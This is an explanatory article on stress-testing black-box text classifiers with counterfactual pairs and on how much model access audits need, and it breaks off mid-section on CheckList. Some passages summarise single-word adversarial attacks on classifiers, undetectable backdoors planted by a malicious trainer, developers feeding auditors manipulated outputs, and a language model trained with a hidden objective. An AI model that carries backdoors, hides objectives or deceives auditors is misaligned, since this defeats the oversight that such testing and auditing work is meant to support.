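# Stress-testing black-box text classifiers before deployment

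## Text classifiers, and why a good test score is not enough

A text classifier is a model that gives a text one label from a fixed set: spam or not spam, complaint or question, safe or unsafe. Most classifiers also return a number with the label, called the *score*. If the score is above a cut-off, the *threshold*, the surrounding software takes an action, such as hiding a post or moving a support ticket to another queue. Developers usually judge a classifier by the share of correct labels it gives on examples kept out of training. A classifier can do very well on that measure and still fail on a message that someone has only reworded. Stress testing is the attempt to find such failures before anyone relies on the labels.

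### From text to action

*Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) compares 25 systems for detecting which telecom customers are about to leave. Each system takes a customer's message and the name of a provider, and returns a probability that the customer intends to leave that provider. If the probability is above 0.5, the message is labelled "churn", the industry's term for losing a customer. A company would probably add a second rule to act automatically when the score is decisive and pass the remaining messages to staff. The threshold therefore needs testing too, because two companies can run the same model and get the same scores, but act on them differently if they set different thresholds.

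Some classifiers check text written by a machine. In an example from *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025), a bank runs a classifier over each of its chatbot's replies before the customer sees it, to make sure the chatbot never gives anything that sounds like financial advice. A classifier that labels a language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe is called a *guard model*. Guard models now cover whole conversations and agent traces (step-by-step logs of what an AI agent did) as well as single prompts and replies (*UniGuard*, 2026).

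The established way to build a text classifier is to fine-tune a language model, such as Google's BERT, that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. Developers continue training the model on labelled examples of their own task, sometimes only a few hundred. Others skip this training and put the question to a general language model in a prompt, then use ordinary code to parse the generated text into a label. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports this arrangement in many corporate systems. Since September 2026, companies can also buy *typed decision models*, which take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer, without generating text. The startup TypeSafe released the first, Jev, which *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presents as a component for ordinary software.

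None of these has replaced the others. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) substituted Jev, with a prompt and no training, for the models in 24 published papers. Jev matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets, but fine-tuning remained the most accurate option. The differences between these systems matter less for stress testing, which only requires that a system take a text and return a label, as all of them do.

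### What a held-out test measures

A *held-out test* evaluates the classifier on examples that developers kept out of training but drew from the same source as the training data. In symbols, let $P$ be the distribution from which both sets of examples come, $f$ the classifier, and $\ell$ a loss that is large when the predicted label is wrong. The held-out test estimates

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

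the average loss on a text $X$ with correct label $Y$. This is a useful quantity. It supports a promise about average performance on future texts, provided that those texts also come from $P$.

Good test scores often don't carry over to new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 examples. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen benign one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One representative classifier reached 0.997 on held-out examples from the same datasets. When Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, the AUC was 0.912.

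The likely cause is that six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any formatting quirk that identified one of these datasets also identified the label. A *shortcut* is a surface feature like this that correlates with the label in the training data and that the classifier uses in place of meaning. The held-out examples had the same quirks, so the shortcut worked on them too. Single-class datasets are only part of the explanation, because the gap between same-source testing and left-out datasets was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mixed both classes. These classifiers took a language model's internal activations as input, but ordinary text models show the same pattern. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, a fine-tuned safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the competition's test data,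 which came from a different distribution.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified a second problem, which lies outside the data and remains even with a better-matched test set. A training pipeline is *underspecified* when it could return many different classifiers with about the same held-out performance. If developers select on held-out performance alone, which of these classifiers they get depends on chance factors, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two models from the same pipeline frequently have different defects, which bad data alone would not explain.

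The clearest demonstration that a good test score is not enough comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard evaluation set. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A model at 0% treated shared words as proof of implication every time, and this could not be detected from its score on the standard evaluation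 set.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five copies from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on the standard inference test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while results on a set of stress tests varied much more. Standard accuracy was a poor predictor of stress-test accuracy, so a team that picked the model with the best held-out accuracy would usually have missed the one that did best on the stress tests. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07 on the test that includes the swapped sentences, between 0.09 and 0.17 on tests of negation, and highest, at around 0.4, for spelling errors.

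They also measured how much models that rate the similarity of two sentences relied on gender. They compared each model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", then repeated this for many other professions. The difference between the two ratings correlated strongly with the real share of women in each profession in some models (0.7) and weakly in others (0.3). The models differed only in their random seeds, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

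BERT is an old model, and some of these problems have since improved. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that larger models rely less on word overlap. Sensitivity to random seeds has persisted more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports significant variation in newer fine-tuned language models, both in accuracy and in which individual examples they get right. The newest classifiers also have odd failures of their own. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun (2026) gave typed decision models questions with two possible answers, "yes" and "no", each with a definition. Swapping the two definitions, and changing nothing else, reduced mean AUC from 93.8% to 23.2%, far below chance, because the models relied on the answer names and largely ignored the definitions.

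### Three kinds of stress test

A *stress test*, in the sense D'Amour and colleagues give the term, starts from an explicit statement of how the classifier should behave and checks it on inputs designed for the purpose. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Stratified* tests split an ordinary test set by some feature, such as the topic of the text or the group it mentions, and compare performance between the parts.
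- *Shifted* tests measure average performance on texts that differ from the training data in a specific way: a new source, say, or added typing errors. Fomin's left-out datasets belong here.
- *Contrastive* tests work on single examples. The tester takes a text $x$, applies one or more alterations $T_1(x), T_2(x), \dots$, and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as they should.

Stratified and shifted tests produce averages, which are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose a classifier does worse on complaints from older customers. The cause may be the writer's age, or those complaints may be longer or concern a product that the training data barely covered. Changing one thing in a text rules out most of these rival explanations, because the rest of the text stays the same.

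Averages can also hide changes that offset each other. *SecJev* (2026), a study of decision models for security work, paraphrased the question put to the model and left the evidence unchanged. Over 1,400 pairs, accuracy dropped by 0.07 to 0.93 percentage points depending on the size of the model, a net loss of between 1 and 13 correct answers. The net loss was this small because some answers went from wrong to right, while between 15 and 38 went from right to wrong.

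### The counterfactual pair

Contrastive tests of text classifiers use *counterfactual pairs*, each made up of an original text and an altered version meant to differ from it in one known respect. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a film review, "This movie is great", whose correct label is positive.

Changing the text to "This movie is brilliant!" is a *label-preserving edit* because the correct label is still positive, so a correct classifier gives both texts the same label. Changing it to "This movie is boring" is a *label-changing edit* because the correct label becomes negative, so a correct classifier changes its label too.

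An edit can change a text's label without adding any new words. Weisser and Lukassen's data include the message "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt", which is bad news for Swisscom. Swapping the two names means Swisscom gains a customer, even though the message still contains the same words.

Testers need both label-preserving and label-changing edits. A classifier that labels every text positive passes all the label-preserving tests because its output never changes. One that switches labels at the slightest change of wording will do well on label-changing tests even if it can't detect the change in meaning.

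The word "counterfactual" causes some confusion here because most definitions, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, reserve it for a minimal edit that changes *the classifier's* label. That definition would be useless for a test, which finds errors by comparing the classifier's label with the correct one. The tester has to establish the correct label of each text independently of the classifier.

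The other definition comes from using altered texts to explain a single decision. Someone whose post a filter has removed may want to know which words were responsible, so the explainer looks for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's label. A changed label is a success here, whereas it is a failure in a test with label-preserving edits. In a third use, developers add altered texts with correct labels to the training set so that the next version of the classifier handles them better. Good results on those texts may then show only that the model has learned those examples, so a fresh test needs new pairs.

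A counterfactual test also differs from an attack, although both submit altered texts. An attacker searches for any input that fools the model and needs only one. Chandler describes such a search from a group at MIT. Their software replaces words in a sentence and records a hit when the classifier's label changes but a language model rates the meaning as unchanged. Most hits needed only one replaced word, and in some applications about 30 words from a 30,000-word vocabulary accounted for almost half of the hits. These results are useful if someone has a motive to get past the classifier, but they don't show how often the bank's ordinary customers will be misclassified because of their phrasing, since the search sought out failures. In a counterfactual test, the tester chooses the edits beforehand and counts every pair, including those the classifier handles correctly. Fomin treats attacks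 and tests on shifted data as complementary checks before release, and attacks and counterfactual tests are complementary too.

### Between training and release

Bhattacharjee and colleagues place such tests "post-training, pre-deployment", when the developers have fixed the weights and the threshold but nobody yet depends on the output. For a prompted model, the wording of the prompt and the exact version of the model must also be fixed. A failure found at this stage requires some repair work and perhaps a delay.

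Developers also check their models during training, using results on validation data to decide when to stop, which of several runs to keep and where to set the threshold. These checks are weak evidence about the final model because they partly shaped it. They may also have been run on a different model. D'Amour and colleagues conclude from their experiments with random seeds that a stress-test result applies to one trained model and does not carry over to its architecture or training method. A model retrained with a new seed therefore needs a new test.

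Monitoring after release has the advantage of using real messages, but it usually lacks the correct labels. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the errors can't be measured until those labels arrive, and periodic checks may take days or weeks to find the problem, according to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026). The classifier's confidence scores give little warning either. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested a toxicity classifier as its numerical input representations drifted away from those it was trained on. Accuracy fell to 51.7% on a balanced dataset, about chance, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. With a counterfactual pair, by contrast, the tester knows how the two labels should relate before submitting anything.

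That second experiment also shows that a test done before release holds only for the version tested, and rented models change quickly. Šuppa and Kopčan ran their experiments on a September 2026 snapshot of Jev 1.13. By mid-November, Weisser and Lukassen were evaluating Jev 1.14 and had set 1.13 aside as an older version. A company that had tested 1.13 and then let its software move to 1.14 would have been running a classifier it had never tested. Even if the model stays the same, requirements and the world change. For this reason, D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, call for a stress-testing protocol for every system meant for real use and expect developers to repeat it.

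## Why access to outputs is enough to run the test, and what it cannot settle

Repeating a stress test for every new version is practical because the tester only has to submit two texts and compare the outputs. *Black-box access* is the ability to do this without seeing the classifier's weights, code or training data. A company can therefore test a classifier that it rents from a supplier who keeps its workings secret. Researchers who study audits of AI systems disagree about how much such tests are worth, partly because they are asking different questions.

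### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels and lists the techniques available at each. With black-box access, auditors can run test sets, write difficult inputs by hand and use a program to search for failures by trial and error. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access gives auditors full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers adjusted in training), its activations (the intermediate values computed for a particular text) and its gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Auditors at this level can also train the model further to see whether unwanted abilities resurface.

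*Outside-the-box* access stands apart from this ladder. It covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests, and an auditor may have all of these without the weights, or the weights without any of these. For a text classifier, the levels come to roughly this:

| What the tester can see | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Label only | Counting flips, comparing labels with the correct ones, searching for failures by trial and error |
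| Label and score | Measuring how far an edit moves the score, trying other thresholds, steering a search towards failures |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Searching much faster, studying which internal features drive a label, training the model further |
| Training data, code and documentation | Tracing a failure to its source, choosing better tests, checking which tests the developer ran |

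Casper and colleagues count probabilities as grey-box information. But most text classifiers return a score in ordinary use, so it makes sense to treat that score as an output. Cen and Alur (2024) do the same in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* with the rating a hiring algorithm gives an applicant.

### Why two outputs are enough

A tester may want to check that a classifier gives a complaint the same label whether the writer mentions being 25 or 75. This property depends only on the function $f$ from texts to labels, so two systems that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, even if one is a language model with billions of weights and the other is a list of keywords.

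The tester can observe the output of $f$ for both texts in a pair, which is unusual in the study of cause and effect. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of an online forum whose users can show a male or a female icon. The forum's owners want to know whether the female icon reduces the number of "likes" a post receives. Let $Y(1)$ be the number of likes a post would get with the female icon and $Y(0)$ the number with the male icon. Each post was published with only one icon, so nobody can observe both numbers for the same post. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

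The owners have to compare different posts instead, and those posts may differ in more than their icons. Perhaps the male icon is the default and only experienced users change it. Experienced users also write more popular posts, so the female icon could seem to make posts more popular even if it has no effect. To get around this, the owners must either assign icons at random or assume that they have measured every relevant difference between the posts.

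A classifier with fixed weights avoids the problem. The tester submits the original text $x$ and records $f(x)$, then submits the altered text $x'$ and records $f(x')$. The first query does not change the classifier, so the tester observes both outcomes for the same case and needs no assumptions about how this text compares with others. Both queries must go to the same version of the classifier, and the tester must not mistake random variation in the outputs for an effect of the edit.

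It remains to compare the outputs. For a label-preserving edit, the tester computes

$$\text{flip}(x, x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq f(x') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a label-changing edit, let $y$ and $y'$ be the correct labels of the original text $x$ and the edited text $x'$. The classifier passes if $f(x) = y$ and $f(x') = y'$. This comparison uses only the classifier's outputs on the two texts and the correct labels, which the tester established independently, so access to the model's weights, activations or training examples would not change the result for any pair.

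Testers can therefore reuse their pairs on other systems. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that altered texts do not depend on the model under study. Its experiments estimated the effects of 24 content changes on three small fine-tuned models and two prompted large language models. Cen and Alur similarly point out that an auditor does not need a new test when a developer changes the architecture, provided that inputs and outputs keep the same form.

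A company that replaces a fine-tuned BERT with a typed decision model can therefore submit the same pairs to the new system. The old results do not carry over, though, and if the new system has an extra label, someone has to review the pairs and decide which texts now belong under it.

### The hard part is the second text

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea that "changing this should make no difference" into a definition. Let $Z$ be some information that should not influence the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

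$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } z, z'.$$

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only among texts whose total probability is zero. The definition applies to each text separately, so good average performance does not satisfy it.

Another example from Feder and colleagues shows the difficulty. A medical research centre trains a classifier to find diagnoses in doctors' notes from several hospitals. Its accuracy drops on notes from new hospitals, and analysis shows that the classifier relies heavily on irrelevant features such as formatting markers. Here $Z$ is the hospital. For a patient who went to Hospital A, $X(z)$ is the note in the file, and $X(z')$ is the note a doctor at Hospital B would have written about the same patient with the same diagnosis.

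No archive contains that second note, so the fundamental problem of causal inference applies again, this time to the input rather than the output. Running the classifier on the note takes a fraction of a second, but someone has to write it first. The writer has to know how a change of hospital affects a note (its headings and abbreviations, perhaps also its length) and make those changes without altering any clinical facts.

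For this reason, Veitch and colleagues say that counterfactual invariance cannot be checked on ordinary data. Their experiments use two kinds of altered text, which differ a lot in quality. For the first, they added a string of letters to common words such as "the" in product reviews. Because they had created this artificial signal, they could reverse it exactly in every review. For the second, they tried to reverse the sentiment of reviews by replacing each adjective found on a positive or negative list with a random one from the opposite list. As they acknowledge, this yields only a limited set of pairs. A review that reads "I sent them back after a day" contains no adjective to swap, so it would stay negative.

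They also derive a check that requires no altered texts. In the hospital example, it compares notes with the same diagnosis and asks whether the classifier's predictions have the same distribution at every hospital:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y,$$

which means that, given the correct label $Y$, the prediction is statistically independent of $Z$. Every counterfactually invariant classifier passes this check, but so do some others. Suppose that moving a note from Hospital A to Hospital B would raise the score of some notes and lower the score of others by a matching amount. The two distributions would then look identical, although the hospital affected every single prediction. Only pairs can reveal this. But a pair can do so only if the second text is a fair rewrite of the first, which the tester has to check separately.

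### What a label hides

Suppose a guard model labels a message "unsafe" when its score exceeds 0.5. The original message scores 0.98. The tester rewords it without changing its meaning, and the score falls to 0.55. Both messages receive the label "unsafe", so a tester who sees only labels records a pass. But the edit removed nearly all of the margin above the threshold, and another rewording of the same kind might well push the score below it. A company that had set its threshold at 0.6 would have let the reworded message through.

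The opposite also happens. If an edit moves the score from 0.51 to 0.49, the tester records a flip, though the classifier's output has hardly changed. A tester with access to scores can distinguish the two cases by recording the change in score as well as the flip:

$$\Delta = s(x') - s(x),$$

where $s$ is the score. In the guard model example, $\Delta$ is $0.55 - 0.98 = -0.43$; in the borderline case it is $-0.02$. The tester can also recompute the number of flips for any other threshold from the same outputs, which helps if nobody has settled the threshold yet.

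Testers who see only labels but can adjust the threshold can still recover the score. They set the threshold at 0.5, see which side the text falls on, move it to the middle of the remaining range and repeat. Seven queries locate the score to within 0.01.

A large change in score is a warning and does not by itself prove an error, because most texts have a correct label but no correct score. It can still have practical consequences that a test counting only flipped labels would miss. If a company acts automatically on scores above 0.9 and sends the rest to staff, a drop from 0.98 to 0.55 means an employee has to read a message that the software would have handled.

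### Nine billion queries

A single failing pair proves that a classifier is not counterfactually invariant, but passing pairs cannot prove that it is, however many there are, because the definition covers every text. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system. If testers draw their pairs at random from a known population, they can estimate how often the classifier fails in that population, but the estimate cannot guarantee how it will handle any particular text.

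Could a tester simply try everything? Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, the MIT study that Chandler's article describes, looked at the smallest possible edit, which replaces one word in a sentence with another. They give typical sizes: a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a dataset of 10,000 sentences with an average of 30 words each. Trying every word at every position in every sentence takes

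$$30{,}000 \times 30 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

queries. At 1,000 queries a second, this would take 104 days. And it covers only single-word replacements in sentences the tester already has. Replacing two words at once gives about 390 billion versions of just one 30-word sentence.

Xu and colleagues define two measures on this grid of sentences and words. Let $D^+$ be the sentences that the classifier labels correctly, $V$ the vocabulary, and $S(x, w)$ the set of sentences made by putting the word $w$ in place of one word of $x$. The *single-word flip capability* of $w$ is the share of sentences whose label it can change from at least one position:

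$$\kappa(w) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D^+ : f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in S(x,w)\}|}{|D^+|}.$$

The *robustness against single-word perturbations*, $\rho$, is the share of all sentence–word combinations in which the word cannot change the label from any position. It equals one minus the average flip capability:

$$\rho(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w).$$

If a vocabulary had four words, with flip capabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the average would be 0.2 and $\rho$ would be 0.8.

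The researchers calculated exact values for a BERT classifier on two tasks by brute force. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews, or 720 and 415 seconds per sentence. The value of $\rho$ was 90.9% for news topics and 83.8% for film reviews. Of the words in the vocabulary, 95% could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the news sentences and 12.4% of the film reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could change as many as 38.7% and 49.4%.

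The "almost half" that Chandler attributes to these words is therefore a share of *sentences*, not of all changed labels. Since almost every word in the vocabulary can change some labels, the top 30 account for well under 1% of the sentence–word combinations that change a label on film reviews. A tester who checked only those words would find failures quickly but miss most of them.

$\rho$ counts every changed label against the classifier, even when the new word changes the sentence's meaning. If "a great film" becomes "an awful film", a good classifier changes its label, and $\rho$ goes down. A perfect classifier would therefore score below 100%, so the shortfall is not an error rate. In their attack experiments, Xu and colleagues counted a changed label as a success only if an automatic measure rated the two sentences as similar in meaning. The attack still succeeded on at least 73% of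 correctly classified sentences in all eight combinations of dataset and classifier, and on more than 80% in seven of them. Human annotators judged that the original label was still correct for 87% of the altered news sentences and 93% of the altered reviews, so some of the successes were not errors by the classifier.

Ordinary accuracy gives little indication of any of this. When the researchers retrained a BERT hate-speech classifier on altered sentences, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.7%, while $\rho$ on test sentences rose from 71.4% to 92.5%. Retraining the film-review classifier raised $\rho$ from 86.4% to 99.8% on training sentences but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences, so most of the apparent improvement was specific to sentences the model had already seen.

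Brute force is too slow for routine use, so Xu and colleagues devised a shortcut. They use the classifier's gradients to estimate which replacements are most likely to change the label, query those first and stop after a long run of failures. The shortcut can miss flips, so its estimate of $\rho$ can be too high but never too low. It also requires access to the model's internals (white-box access), even though $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are defined only in terms of outputs.

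Without gradients, a tester can still estimate how often a defined kind of edit causes trouble, but finding the worst cases is inefficient. $\rho$ is an average, so random sampling estimates it well. A tester could draw 2,000 sentence–word combinations at random and try each word at all of the roughly 30 positions in its sentence. That takes about 60,000 queries, and the estimate of $\rho$ would usually be within two percentage points of the true value. Finding the 30 most powerful words in a vocabulary of 30,000 is much harder because the tester needs a separate estimate for each word.

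### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues focus mainly on outside audits of advanced AI systems, where developers have usually allowed auditors to query the system and do little else. They argue that such audits can't support strong conclusions, partly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Auditors rely on their own ideas about which inputs matter, so failures that nobody thought of stay hidden. Deliberately planted failures are the extreme case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a secret trigger that no efficient program can find by querying it, and that in some types of model the trigger stays hidden even from someone with the weights and training data.

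One example from Casper and colleagues is very close to a counterfactual test. An auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics, answering differently if a user claims to be conservative or liberal. With access only to outputs, the auditor can try examples and look for differences. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If it were impossible to tell conservative users from liberal ones from the activations, that would be better evidence that the model never treats them differently. Casper and colleagues add, however, that the methods for reading activations are still imperfect. Finding a trace also would not prove that the answers differ, because a model may represent a user's politics without using them.

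They also object that queries don't reveal a system's components. What looks like one classifier may be a keyword filter followed by a language model and a rule that overrides some of its labels. This may not matter for a release decision, since users will encounter the whole system, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to repair it. In the MIT study, inserting the word "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news. The outputs show that the insertion changed the label, but not whether the cause was the training data or a rule written by hand, which call for different repairs.

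Explanations built from outputs can mislead for a related reason. Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods for explaining decisions fail to identify which features of the input caused the output. Counterfactual pairs can still support a narrow causal claim. If the two texts differ in one word and the label changes, the replacement caused the change in that text. This doesn't establish that the classifier relies on the new word. Replacing "bank" with "online" also removes "bank", and the removal may have caused the change. The same replacement may have no effect in a different sentence.

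Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust a model's outputs on them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Counterfactual pairs are especially vulnerable if a company publishes them, since a supplier can train on them. The company can guard against this by keeping some pairs private.

### The reply

Cen and Alur ask what an auditor would learn from each kind of access alone. An auditor may learn from the training data that a group is missing, but developers can train very different models on the same data. An auditor may also find questionable choices in the training procedure. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who examined the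 procedure earlier might have questioned that weighting, but could not have known exactly how the finished system would behave, because one procedure can also produce many different models.

Only access to the trained model avoids this problem, and querying it is the weakest form of such access. Cen and Alur compare querying to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Such access also lets developers keep their trade secrets, and lets auditors examine situations that have not yet arisen and apply one standard procedure to many systems.

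Cen and Alur concede that access to outputs will not always be enough. Queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and they don't necessarily show how to correct a fault, a point on which Cen and Alur cite and agree with Casper and colleagues. The two positions are much closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that auditors need at least the outputs, and Casper and colleagues say that rigorous audits need more, so they can both be right. Neither paper gives a reason to examine a classifier's internals just to check whether it labels two particular texts correctly.

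Cen and Alur overstate their case when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditor tests the same system that customers will use and the developer passes on its answers unchanged. Later in the same paper, they list manipulation by developers as an open problem. A team testing its own classifier has little reason to worry about this. A company testing a supplier's classifier should submit its pairs through the same interface, and to the same version, that it will use after release.

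### Newer evidence

Cen returned to the question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026), which measured how much each extra level of access helps an audit. The researchers trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it received and how large it was.

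One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. With reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Their explanation is that the gap is calculated from average outputs, so the outputs contain the relevant information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. The same reasoning applies to a flip rate, which is also an average over outputs.

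A second task produced the opposite result. In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's output for a different input. Probes given only labels did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50 however many queries they had, because a "yes" label looks the same whichever input produced it. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, and adding all of the model's hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11. If testers have reason to distrust the party supplying the outputs, more pairs will not solve their problem, but deeper access may help.

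These audited classifiers were tiny networks with five numerical inputs, so the figures themselves may not carry over to text. The third task was to detect lies in the replies of four large language models. Probes trained on 3,000 examples without access to hidden layers reached an average AUC of 0.90. With access to a single hidden layer as well, they reached 0.92 after just 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000, so extra data only partly made up for the lack of internal access. The advantage also depended on the type of lie. With full access and all the data, the average AUC was 0.99 on the type the probes were trained on and 0.67 on new types.

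Comparing outputs is a poor way to look for a model's hidden purpose, because the question is why the model behaves as it does. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team limited to queries did not.

Other recent work on auditing also holds that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats timely black-box access as the minimum for assessing advanced systems and says high-stakes questions are likely to require more, though in practice developers decide what access outsiders get, and often only let them send queries. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) classes robustness tests as one type of evidence, to be weighed alongside logs, documentation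 and development records. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) builds the level of access into its statistics, because an auditor who sees only labels has different data from one who also sees scores.

*Access Denied* (2025) argues that better access would have avoided many disputes over audit methods. This is plausible where an outside auditor has to guess which data a system uses or whom it affects, but a developer running counterfactual tests before release usually has the weights and training data. It is sensible for the developer to run the comparison on outputs, which is all it needs, and to inspect the model when a pair fails to find out why.

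## How the altered texts are written

Most of the work in a counterfactual test is writing the altered text. At first people did this by hand. Later methods automated more of the work, which made pairs of texts easier to produce but left testers less sure what had changed and whether the correct label had changed too. The one-line review "It is great for kids", an example from *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), is enough to show how the methods differ.

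### Edits by hand

Editors start with the original text, its correct label and some instructions. An editor who has to make a positive review negative will probably add "not", as in "It is not great for kids". According to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024), the usual instructions are to change as little as possible, keep the text fluent, vary the kinds of change and follow any rules of the task. For example, an altered question about a passage must still have an answer in that passage.

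Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned such edits into a testing method. A *contrast set* is a group of small variations on one test example, close to the point where the correct label changes. Formally, let $d$ be a measure of the distance between two texts. A contrast set for the text $x$ is any sample from

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\},$$

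the texts $x'$ within a short distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, each with its correct label $y'$. Usually the sample contains only texts whose label differs from that of $x$. In practice, Gardner and colleagues define no distance and let experts judge which texts are close enough.

The experts, ideally the people who built the dataset, first list the abilities the task requires. They then draw examples from the test set and edit each one with that list in mind. They don't look at any model's outputs while editing, because doing so would skew the edited set towards that model's quirks.

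A small edit to a long text can involve several changes. In one negative film review, the director's effort added up "to so very little", the gags were "copious" and the film failed to connect with its audience. In the expert's positive version, the effort has "come to fruition", the gags are "hilarious" and the film connects deeply with its audience. The rest of the review is nearly the same, including any surface features that happened to accompany negative reviews in the training data. A classifier that relies on those features will still label the review negative and fail the test.

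Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. A BERT classifier was 93.8% accurate on the original test set of IMDb film reviews and 84.2% accurate on 488 altered reviews. People found the altered reviews about as easy as the originals, and researchers who had not written them labelled 93.9% correctly, compared with 94.3% of the originals. Another model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 86.1% to 71.1%.

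Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, report a larger fall for natural language inference. Editors revised only one of the two sentences in each example. A model trained on 500,000 ordinary examples scored 90.4% on the originals, 74.3% when editors had revised the second sentence and 54.3% when they had revised the first. The likely reason is that the label can often be predicted from the second sentence alone. A model that saw only that sentence got 69% of the ordinary test right, and a classifier that relies on it will often miss a change in the first.

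Writing edits by hand is slow. Most of the edits by Gardner and colleagues took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, and those by Kaushik and colleagues took four to five minutes each, according to Wu and colleagues. People also tend to make the same obvious changes. Wu and colleagues note that an editor who thinks of "not great for kids" may never think of "great for no one", which is just as negative but doesn't use "not".

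### Templates and word lists

A template replaces parts of a sentence with slots, and software fills the slots from lists. For example, a review could become "It is {adjective} for {group}", with four adjectives (great, fun, awful, boring) and three groups (kids, adults, families). This gives 12 sentences, or 24 with an optional "not". The tester only has to sort the adjectives into positive and negative once to know the correct label of every sentence.

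The best-known tool of this kind is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed as a grid. Its rows are abilities such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events. Its columns are types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a batch of simple sentences with known labels, usually from a template.
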